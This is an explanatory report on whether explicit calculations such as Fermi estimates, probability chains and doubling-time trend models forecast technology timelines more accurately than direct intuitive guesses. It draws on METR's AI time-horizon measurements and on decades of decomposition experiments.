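# Do Back-of-Envelope Models Forecast Technology Timelines Better Than Intuition?

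## What is a back-of-envelope model, and what would it mean to beat intuition?

Technology forecasters try to predict when a technology will appear, how well it will work and how fast people will take it up. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern discipline to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed future military technology for the US Army Air Forces. Governments and companies have since asked forecasters when fusion power, driverless cars, robots and artificial intelligence will arrive.

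A forecaster can estimate when a technology will arrive by weighing what she knows and naming a date. This is a holistic judgement, also called intuition or a direct guess. She can instead write down a calculation whose inputs and arithmetic another person can check, which is an explicit model. An explicit model short enough to work out by hand is a back-of-envelope model.

Holistic judgements can be made slowly and by groups. In a Delphi survey, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. The result is still a holistic judgement unless the experts also write out the steps that led them to their dates.

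Writing the steps down can help because people often know more than they use in a direct guess. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Asked for its yearly circulation, most people would say they have no idea, yet they would reject both 100 million and anything under 1,000. A calculation lets them use this partial knowledge. However, every part of a calculation adds its own error, and a forecaster may leave out things she knows but cannot turn into a number.

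### Four kinds of explicit model

To make a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, someone breaks an unknown quantity into parts, guesses each part and combines the guesses. For example, to estimate how many hairdressers work in a town of 30,000 people, one could assume that each resident has six haircuts a year, or 180,000 in total, and that a hairdresser does ten a day on 240 days a year, or 2,400. The town then has work for about 75 hairdressers. Researchers use the term "decomposition" for the general technique of judging parts separately and then combining them.

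A probability chain applies the same idea to an event. The forecaster lists the steps the event requires and multiplies their probabilities, each one conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a traveller thinks that her train has a 90% chance of running on time, that she has an 80% chance of catching her connection if it does, and that the last bus home has a 95% chance of running if she makes the connection. Her chance of getting home by that route is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%. If she estimated the 80% from all her past journeys, including those with late trains, she would count the late trains twice.

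Other forecasters ignore the inner workings of the case and look at how similar cases turned out. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to learn from, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. A family whose builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks can ask ten neighbours who had the same work done. If seven waited longer than six weeks, the base rate of overrun is 70%.

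A trend model projects a measured rate of change forward, either over time or with cumulative production. A child who is 120 centimetres tall and grows six centimetres a year will reach 150 centimetres in five years. The same calculation gives a height of three metres after thirty years, which shows how trend models go wrong. Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the power of computer chips, is the best-known trend in technology.

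### The simplest timeline model

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, so their performance doubles in a roughly constant time. If the present level is L, then after n doublings it is L × 2ⁿ. The forecaster wants the n at which this equals the level the technology needs, and that n is the base-2 logarithm of the required level divided by the present one. Multiplying by the doubling time turns a number of doublings into a number of years:

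years to go = log₂(required level ÷ present level) × doubling time

If a quantity must grow 1,000-fold before a technology arrives, it must double about ten times, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. At one doubling a year, the technology is ten years away. With a doubling time of eight months, it is about 6.6 years away, and with eighteen months, about 15.

AI forecasters often use this formula, mostly with data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which the fitted curve gives the AI an even chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure,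 includes a worked forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that rate, reaching a horizon of one month of human work would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release.

The same passage shows that the doubling time is the input that deserves the most care. If it is twice as long, the forecast date moves 4.8 years later, but if o1's true horizon was only half of 39 minutes, the date moves later by one doubling time, about 0.6 years. The time remaining is proportional to the doubling time but depends on the logarithm of the present horizon, which shrinks the effect of errors in that horizon.

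### The judgement inside the model

A forecaster has to choose the numbers that go into the formula. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it found a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 but 130.8 days since 2023. Eight doublings would take 4.3 years at the first rate and 2.9 years at the second. Both measurements are correct, so the forecaster has to judge which period better resembles the future. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the faster rate because that rate covers the period in which people have applied frontier AI to research. A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), assumed a doubling every four months for personal planning and estimated that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings, or 20 months, away.

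The forecaster must also judge whether the trend will last. Extrapolation assumes continuity, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A forecaster can add a cause to the model, but this requires new assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that if growth in computing power halves, growth in the horizon halves too. Under an assumed slowdown in computing growth, its model puts the one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

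The present level in the formula is less certain than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, which would change the forecast date only modestly. The error is much larger if the tasks are unlike the work the forecaster cares about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated that benchmark-based horizons, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the benchmark horizon, in which case the delay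 would be longer than five doublings at the benchmark's pace.

Even once the required level is settled, some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the formula counts 3.3 doublings for each. Forecasters also can't measure the required level, because it depends on what they decide it means for AI to have "arrived". Choosing a horizon of a month instead of 40 hours adds two doublings.

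So the written model still relies on intuition, but applies it to several smaller questions (which period, which tasks, what threshold?) instead of one large one (what year?). This helps only if people judge the smaller questions better. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* makes this an explicit rule, recommending decomposition only when the parts can be estimated more accurately, or more confidently, than the whole. When the parts are multiplied, the main danger is correlated errors. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one had been 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product would have been only 4% too low. Technology forecasts are prone to correlated errors because a forecaster who is optimistic about a technology in general will tend to be optimistic about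 every part of it.

In practice forecasters also adjust a model's answer. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Recent doublings looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Within weeks METR measured a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Her January figure combined a model with judgment, as most published timelines do.

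### How to score a forecast

Researchers commonly score an estimate of a quantity by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. A perfect estimate scores 1, and guesses of 50 and 200 for a true value of 100 both score 2. MacGregor and Armstrong average across people using the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n ratios), which keeps one wild guess from dominating the result.

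Cotra's forecast is an example. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to the press account *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the bare trend of just under 20 hours was too low by a factor of a little over 2, Cotra's adjusted forecast of 24 hours was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and her revised forecast of over 100 hours was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. These ratios are provisional because the year is not quite over and the measurement is rough. They still show that a large error in a fast-growing quantity can mean only a small error in a date. With a doubling time of 3.6 months,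 an error of a factor of 1.7 shifts the date by less than three months.

For a yes-or-no event, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest exactly when p equals q, so she cannot improve her expected score by exaggerating or hedging. A forecast of a date can be scored this way if it is rewritten as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the technology will exist by the end of 2030, by the end of 2035 and so on.

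A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving every event in a class the same base rate, without indicating which events will happen. The Brier score rewards both calibration and giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

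For dates, the natural measure is the signed error, which is the forecast year minus the actual year. A forecast of 2020 for something that arrived in 2030 scores −10, and a negative average across many forecasts means that forecasters tended to expect things too soon. One forecast ten years early and another ten years late average to zero, so it helps to report the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, as well. The full error is still unknown for technologies that have not yet arrived. A forecast of 2015 for something that still does not exist in December 2026 is already at least eleven years too early. Dropping such cases makes forecasters look less over-optimistic than they were.

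### What a fair test needs

Testing whether explicit models beat intuition requires putting the same question to both, giving both the same information, recording both forecasts beforehand and checking them against an unambiguous outcome. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment is a laboratory example. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them either to estimate quantities directly, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year, or to work through a decomposition, which breaks the estimate into parts. The correct answers came from almanacs and fact books. Decomposition helped on some kinds of question and hurt on others. Because different people used each method, no one's direct estimate could influence their own calculation.

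In that design, the experimenters wrote the decompositions and the participants only estimated the parts, which is a poor match for technology forecasting. Someone forecasting fusion power also has to build the model, and may build a bad one.

Real forecasts of technology rarely meet all four conditions. Modellers often write their models years after the intuitive forecasts were made, so they know more. They have usually formed a hunch of their own and can adjust the inputs until the result seems reasonable, which makes the model partly a record of their intuition. Recording the model beforehand matters because changing only the starting year of a trend can move the answer from 4.3 years to 2.9, so anyone choosing after the event can find a model that would have beaten intuition.

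The outcome being forecast can also change. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and by November it had added longer ones, so a January forecast of the time horizon would be scored against a different set of tasks in December. "Driverless cars" and "human-level AI" are even harder to score, since two people can watch the same events and disagree about whether the technology has arrived.

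Accuracy is only one reason to write a calculation down. The National Research Council argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate if it leads to a better decision, and that a model's specific output matters less than how it responds to different inputs. A written model also lets a critic dispute the doubling time while accepting the rest, and it shows the forecaster what to change when new data arrive. She could reasonably prefer an explicit model for these reasons even if it were no more accurate than her hunches. But they don't count in a comparison of accuracy, which depends on how close each forecast comes to the actual date.

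## Do Fermi estimates beat direct guesses in experiments?

Psychologists have run experiments on Fermi estimation since the 1970s, usually by asking students for quantities that the experimenters could look up. Estimating the parts and combining them was much more accurate than guessing directly on some questions and much less accurate on others. How errors combine explains part of the difference.

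### How errors combine in a product

Suppose someone estimates a quantity by multiplying two parts. If she puts the first at twice its true value and the second at a third of its true value, her answer is two-thirds of the right one. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Let e₁ be the logarithm of her estimate of the first part divided by its true value, and so on for the other parts. Then

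log(estimate ÷ true value) = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Part of each error is bias, which a whole group of people share, and the rest is scatter, which differs from person to person. Biases simply add up. Scatter grows more slowly, because a person who guesses high on one part may guess low on another. For two parts,

variance of the total error = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, which measure their typical size, and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. For n parts with the same σ and the same correlation between every pair, the variance of the total error is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

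If a Fermi estimate multiplies four parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4 when the errors are independent. The factor rises to about 9 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 16 when the correlation is 1. Someone whose direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10 would gain a lot of accuracy from splitting the estimate in the first case, gain almost none in the second and lose some in the third.

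Independent errors in a Fermi estimate cancel only partly. Fermi estimators often say that their errors cancel out, and *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) gives this as one reason to expect better answers from decomposition. If four multiplied parts are each typically off by a factor of 2, their product is typically off by a factor of about 4. That is much better than the factor of 16 that would result if every error went the same way, but worse than the error on any single part. Decomposition therefore beats a direct guess only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. With n independent and equally hard parts, the typical error on each, measured in logarithms, must be smaller than the error of the direct guess divided by √n.

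Decomposition can reduce the random error in some probability estimates. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a formula for the random error in a probability calculated from component judgements, and compares it with the error of a direct assessment. Suppose a commuter estimates her chance of being late by averaging her chance if it rains and her chance if it stays dry, weighted by the probability of each kind of weather. Averaging shrinks errors, so if she knows that rain has a 50% chance, and her two other judgements have independent errors of size σ, her answer has an error of only about 0.7σ. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) found that graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions more accurately and consistently when they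 used this kind of split than when they answered directly. This advantage doesn't extend to a product of quantities or to a probability chain, where the errors add.

### The 1975 experiment

Armstrong and his colleagues gave 151 Wharton School students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco American farmers produced in 1969. A random half of each class answered directly, and the other half filled in a worksheet of smaller questions. For tobacco, these covered the US population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, the number they smoked a day, the number of cigarettes made from a pound of tobacco and the share of the crop exported. There were similar questions for pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the worksheets without knowing the answers.

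The students answered in three groups, which allowed 13 comparisons between the methods. The worksheets did worse in one, tied in another and did significantly better in nine. The worksheets were especially good at preventing very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of worksheet answers.

Across all 13 comparisons, the median improvement was a factor of 1.9, measured by dividing the direct guessers' median error ratio by the worksheet users'. Some results were much more striking, but they were noisy, with about 25 people on each side. For tobacco, the improvement was a factor of 49 in the first group (from 103 to 2.1), but only 2.4 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

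The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent to a radio contest, and the answer was 66.5 million. In the two groups that tried it, the median error ratios were 831 and 351 for direct guesses, and 148 and 185 for worksheet answers. The worksheet helped, but the typical answer was still wrong by a factor of more than 100. A misprint in the published article changed the correct answer to 66.5 billion, which is over ten postcards for every person then alive. Two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong reported that other papers had repeated the misprinted figure without anyone questioning it.

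### Large numbers and small ones

The 1975 results suggested that decomposition helps most when people know least. In 1994, MacGregor and Armstrong more narrowly expected decomposition to help with quantities that are both very large and very uncertain, because people have little feeling for large numbers and a calculation can let them avoid judging one directly. Their 280 participants made 1,078 estimates on ten questions, six with answers in the millions or billions and four with answers of about 4,000 or less.

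The table gives the average error ratio for each method. The last column is the direct error ratio divided by the worked one, so a value above 1 means the calculation helped.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct guess | Worked estimate | Direct ÷ worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
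| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Land area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 19.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
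| Bushels of wheat a year, world | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

Calculation was more accurate than direct guessing on five of the six large quantities but less accurate on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as approximately 20-fold, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other and took the median difference, 19.78. On that measure, a fall from 93 to 2 would count as the same improvement as a fall from 193 to 102. Dividing the ratios, as in the last column, gives a median improvement by a factor of about 4. Their figure of 458% for the harm on the small quantities has the same flaw, and dividing gives a median loss by a factor of about 1.4.

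Calculation was significantly better than direct guessing on the questions about land area, car accidents, wheat and the coin, and significantly worse on the one about Argentine immigrants. The differences on the other five questions were not statistically significant.

The car accident result, the most dramatic in the table, should also be treated with caution. MacGregor and Armstrong report that a quarter of the worked estimates were at or below about 1.2 million. Those estimates were off by a factor of at least 20, which alone would push the geometric mean error ratio above 2, so either the quartile or the reported mean must be wrong. The median improvement would still be about 4 even if the true error ratio for these worked estimates were as high as 14.

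The question about Argentine immigration to the US shows how a calculation can fail. The middle half of direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000. People who worked through the parts had to estimate the US population and the number of Argentine immigrants per resident, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. The true rate is roughly one immigrant for every 90,000 residents, and few people can judge a fraction that small. The median estimate of the population on this question was also off by a factor of nearly 2, an error people could have avoided by looking the number up.

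*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor's later review, extends the advice to quantities in an unfamiliar unit. This is sensible, because the size of a number depends on its unit. The land area of the United States is 3.5 million in square miles but 3.5 in millions of square miles. The cut-off for an extreme number is also arbitrary. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined it as more than seven digits, then changed this to seven or more for the new experiment. The answer to the area question, one of their clearest successes, has exactly seven digits, so it counts as extreme only under the second definition.

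### Bias and scatter

Much of the benefit of Fermi estimates on large quantities came from removing a shared tendency to guess too low. At least three-quarters of the direct guesses for land area, car accidents and men's trousers were too low. For car accidents, three-quarters of the direct guesses were below about 1.5 million, while the true number was 24.1 million.

MacGregor and Armstrong reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed an experiment that MacGregor had run with Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1988. They averaged each group's answers before comparing them with the truth, so individual scatter largely cancelled out. On six large and uncertain quantities, such as the number of cigarettes, the averaged direct guess was wrong by a factor of 99 and the averaged worked estimate by a factor of 3. On five smaller quantities where people broadly agreed, such as the number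 of physicians, the direct guess was slightly better, with an error factor of 1.8 against 2.3. Averaging more direct guesses would not have closed the gap on the large quantities, because people's errors tended to be in the same direction.

A calculation can also replace one bias with another. In the 1994 experiment, most direct guesses for men's trousers were too low, but about three-quarters of the worked estimates were too high, and the middle half of them ranged from 117 million to 3.4 billion. The answers for athletic shoes also moved upwards, and more than three-quarters of the worked estimates were too high. This would explain why calculation improved accuracy so little on those two questions.

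Participants were badly overconfident with either method. Direct guessers expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. Those who made Fermi estimates expected 33%, but 9% did. Fermi estimation made people slightly less confident and helped them avoid enormous errors, but it did not give them more answers within 10% of the truth.

### When people build their own calculation

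The researchers wrote the decompositions in all of these experiments. Armstrong and his colleagues also ran a side test in which 11 students broke down two problems themselves and 11 others used a ready-made worksheet. The students who wrote their own decompositions did worse on both, but with so few people the differences were not significant.

Fifty years later, *Deliberation in Guesstimation* (Salikutluk and Jäkel, 2025) reported an experiment closer to what a forecaster does. Ten German university students answered six questions whose answers were not available online, such as how many smartphone users there are in Dhaka. Each student first gave a gut answer within 30 seconds, then had eight minutes to find a better one with a calculator and Google but no worksheet.

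In the raw data, the typical gut answer was off by a factor of about 36 and the typical worked answer by a factor of about 29, a difference that could easily be chance. But worked answers had almost no bias. On average they were slightly too high, while gut answers were about ten times too low. Worked answers were also more scattered, because a few students made very complicated calculations that came out more than 10,000 times too high.

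Salikutluk and Jäkel then corrected answers where recordings of the students thinking aloud showed that someone had misread a question, skipped a planned step or mistyped a number. After these corrections the worked answers were significantly better, and 63% of them improved on the gut answer. Correcting for a misleading question is fair, but correcting slips is more doubtful as a test of the method, because people who build models make slips and gut answers involve no arithmetic. The students could also search the web only in the second round, and a student who learned that millions of people live in Dhaka could improve her guess without calculating anything.

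The recordings show that students still relied on intuition while calculating. They fell back on a guess in 17 of the trials. They also adjusted a figure 19 times because it felt wrong. For example, one student calculated that an Oscar-winning actress makes 120 films in her career, then cut this to 100. Their most common strategy was to replace a question they couldn't answer with a similar one, for instance by using applications to the University of Mannheim in place of applications to their own university.

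Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, tested a version of this substitution. They asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as how long a grey wolf lives, twice. Before the second estimate, they told some people to think of two similar animals and others to assume that their first answer was wrong, while a control group received no strategy. In every group, the average of a person's two answers was closer to the truth than the first answer on 52% to 54% of the items. The strategies did not differ significantly on that measure, but when the researchers took the size of errors into account, thinking of similar animals produced a larger gain than assuming the first answer was wrong. They call the similar-animals strategy Fermian, but it involves no multiplication, so the study provides little evidence about decomposition.

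### Fermi estimation in groups

The largest recent study is *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026). It consists of three online studies in Argentina, in which people estimated quantities alone, discussed some of them in a chatroom and then estimated again. The researchers measured error relative to the spread of people's answers to each question, so their figures are not error ratios.

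In the first study, 125 groups of four discussed the questions however they liked. Ten trained raters then read the conversations and scored how far each group had broken the problem into parts. Groups with higher scores made smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in error. The groups that calculated had not started with better individual guesses, but they chose their own method, so they may have differed in other ways.

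The researchers preregistered the second experiment by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned half of 60 groups to split each problem into smaller ones and the other half to share their first guesses and combine them. The groups that split the problems did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26, p = 0.04). The evidence is thin, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.09 to 0.61, which includes zero.

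The study also lacked a third set of groups that could discuss the questions as they wished, so it is unclear whether the Fermi instructions helped or the pooling instructions got in the way of a useful conversation. Raters scored 90 conversations from the Fermi groups and 89 from the pooling groups, but the comparison of errors covers only 60 and 69 of them, perhaps because some groups failed to agree on an answer. The researchers also had a rule for discarding estimates far from the middle of people's first guesses, which would hide the occasional wild result of a bad calculation.

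In the third study, all 160 participants received the Fermi instructions. Half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Those in groups ended with smaller errors, again by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Phrases such as "too much" or "better" were more common in the group conversations, and people who used more of them later made smaller errors, so the groups' advantage may come from members catching one another's bad assumptions. The lone participants also improved on the questions they worked through, but no one in the study spent the same five minutes reconsidering alone without Fermi instructions, so the extra time might explain that improvement.

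The eight questions mostly had fairly small numbers as answers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked for the goals scored at the 2014 World Cup (171), the episodes of *Friends* (236) and the kilograms of ice cream an Argentine eats in a year (7). Even the answer for South America's population had three digits, because they asked for it in millions. By MacGregor and Armstrong's rule, decomposition should have helped little on such questions, so the small advantage in the second study is mild evidence against the rule. It doesn't directly contradict the rule, because the groups were compared with pooled guesses and their members could correct one another.

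### Work times and forecasts

Few experiments have asked people to split up a question about time. Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students how long they would take to finish software projects, both as a whole and task by task. The students gave single figures and ranges of possible times. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of those ranges, where only one or two in a hundred should have. Neither splitting the project into tasks nor training in estimation made the ranges more realistic, but asking the students to set generous upper and lower limits helped.

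That result concerns the width of the ranges. The programmers were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, and Connolly and Dean concluded that the best level of detail may depend on the task, the person and how someone asks for the estimate. Still, the result suggests that listing the steps in a project may not show how uncertain its completion date is.

In a 2006 review of research on judgmental forecasting, Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly few experiments that compared decomposition with a control group forecasting holistically. The Effective Altruism Forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes the passage. In one such experiment, from 1990, Edmundson asked people to extend a series of past figures. Those who judged the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately were more accurate than those who forecast the next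 values directly. In another, from 2005, Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson found that when several special events had disturbed a series at once, people did better if they estimated each event's effect separately.

Both results favour decomposition, but the participants had a history of data in front of them. A forecaster extending a trend in battery prices has similar data, but one guessing when a new kind of reactor will work does not. Lawrence and colleagues also observed that many proposals for decomposition rested on an "act of faith" that it must improve accuracy, or on its leaving a record that others can inspect. They cited a 1993 argument by Goodwin and Wright that decomposition can make forecasts worse when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out.

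### From almanacs to dates

An experimenter can look up the answer to an almanac question, and participants could often have looked up some of the parts too. A technology forecaster can look up today's performance but not the next decade's rate of improvement, which matters more to the date. The parts of an almanac question are also fairly independent. For example, average family size has little to do with the share of families who own a camera. In a technology forecast, a fall in investment could slow the growth of computing power, the hiring of researchers and the building of factories together. In the four-part example above, raising the correlation between the parts from 0 to 0.5 increased the typical error from a factor of 4 to a factor of 9.

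The size of the number also matters, and the number of years until a technology arrives is small and familiar. Someone who says ten years when the answer is thirty has an error ratio of 3, which leaves a calculation little error to remove compared with the gains MacGregor and Armstrong found for land area or wheat. Under their rule, a forecaster would guess the number of years directly but calculate the large quantities behind it, such as how much computing power a system will need or how many batteries a country must build.

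In the simplest timeline model, errors in such large quantities also have a reduced effect on the date. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every year and a forecaster must estimate how much further it has to grow. If her estimate were off by a factor of 34, as the direct guesses were for the area of the United States, her date would be wrong by about five years. If it were off by a factor of 1.7, as the worked estimates were, her date would be wrong by nine months. But for Argentine immigrants, where calculation made the estimates worse, the equivalent errors would be a little over two years for the direct guesses and five and a half for the worked estimates.

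## Does multiplying the probabilities of steps improve forecasts of events?

Many questions about technology ask whether something will happen by a certain year, and a forecaster can answer them with a probability chain. For three steps the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The multiplication rule gives the exact probability that every step happens. This equals the probability of the event only if the steps together are enough to bring it about and it cannot happen any other way.

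Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a small number even when each step is likely. If ten steps each have an 80% chance and none affects the others, all ten will happen about 11% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, that falls to about 3%. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about every step will therefore be far too pessimistic about the event.

### When the steps share a cause

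Suppose the ten steps all depend on how much money investors put into a technology. Each step has a 95% chance if funding is plentiful and a 65% chance if it is scarce. The forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the average chance of a step is still 80%. But the chance that all ten steps happen is 60% with plentiful funding and about 1% with scarce funding, which averages to 31%. That is nearly three times the 11% chance if the steps were independent.

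The multiplication rule also gives 31% if she estimates each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The first step has a probability of 80%. If it happens, plentiful funding becomes more likely, so the second step's probability rises to 83%. The probability reaches 91% by the sixth step and 94% by the tenth. Using 80% for all ten steps ignores what she would have learned from the earlier successes.

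Correlated errors make a Fermi estimate less reliable. When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, overlooking a cause the steps share makes the answer too low. The answer can also be too high if the forecaster overlooks that success at one step makes a later one harder, as when fast progress in a technology leads governments to restrict it.

### The case that chains run low

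In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to argue that people should never forecast by multiplying the probabilities of stages.

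One surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the same argument, concedes this and looks at the later stages instead. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets implied 75%. This gap is better evidence that Silver had not imagined how strong a candidate Trump would be if he got that far. It is still one case, though, and by March the traders knew how large Trump's wins were, which Silver could not have known.

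The first of three faults Yudkowsky identifies is poor conditioning. People estimate the probability of each step from the world as they now see it, without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Even people who know they should make that assumption don't change their picture of the world enough when they only imagine a surprise.

The second is leaving out alternative routes. The traveller from earlier in this report had a 68% chance of getting home by train and bus. If she also had a 50% chance of finding a lift whenever that plan failed, her chance of getting home would be 84%.

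The third problem is that people are reluctant to write probabilities near 1. If ten steps each have a 97% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 74%. Someone who thinks 97% sounds overconfident and writes 90% for each step will get 35%. A sceptic can lower the answer further by listing more steps.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that chains give systematically low answers, and attributes this mostly to poor conditioning. Forecasters often build a chain because somebody else thinks the event is likely. If the early steps come true, the other person probably understands the subject better, and the forecaster should move towards that person's numbers for the remaining steps. This is hard to do when only imagining that the early steps have come true, because the forecaster may not know how the other person reasons.

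Jeff Kaufman had published a chain of probabilities for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and Yudkowsky had called it an egregious example. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. A commenter doubted that anyone could condition about 30 probabilities properly. Kaufman's numbers implied roughly a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, that might be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make revival more likely.

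Kaufman also objected that two examples, Silver's and his own, were too few to establish a fallacy. He pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the rates for such steps to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and said that this works much better than guessing the final rate. His example supports the arithmetic, but forecasters of a new technology lack the data that businesses have. A business can measure each rate among the visitors who reached that step, so its rates are already conditional.

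### The opposite bias

Direct guesses about events with several requirements are also biased, usually upwards. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, which is impossible. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that people do this at least 80% of the time for some events and very rarely for others. In a 1974 passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributes a related error to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little for the others. If an event requires ten steps that each have an 80% chance, someone who starts at 80% may not adjust all the way down to the 11% she would get by multiplying.

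Multiplying the probabilities of steps and guessing the event's probability directly can err in opposite directions. Multiplying helps most when the steps are independent and the forecaster has overlooked how many there are, and it does the most harm when a single cause drives all the steps.

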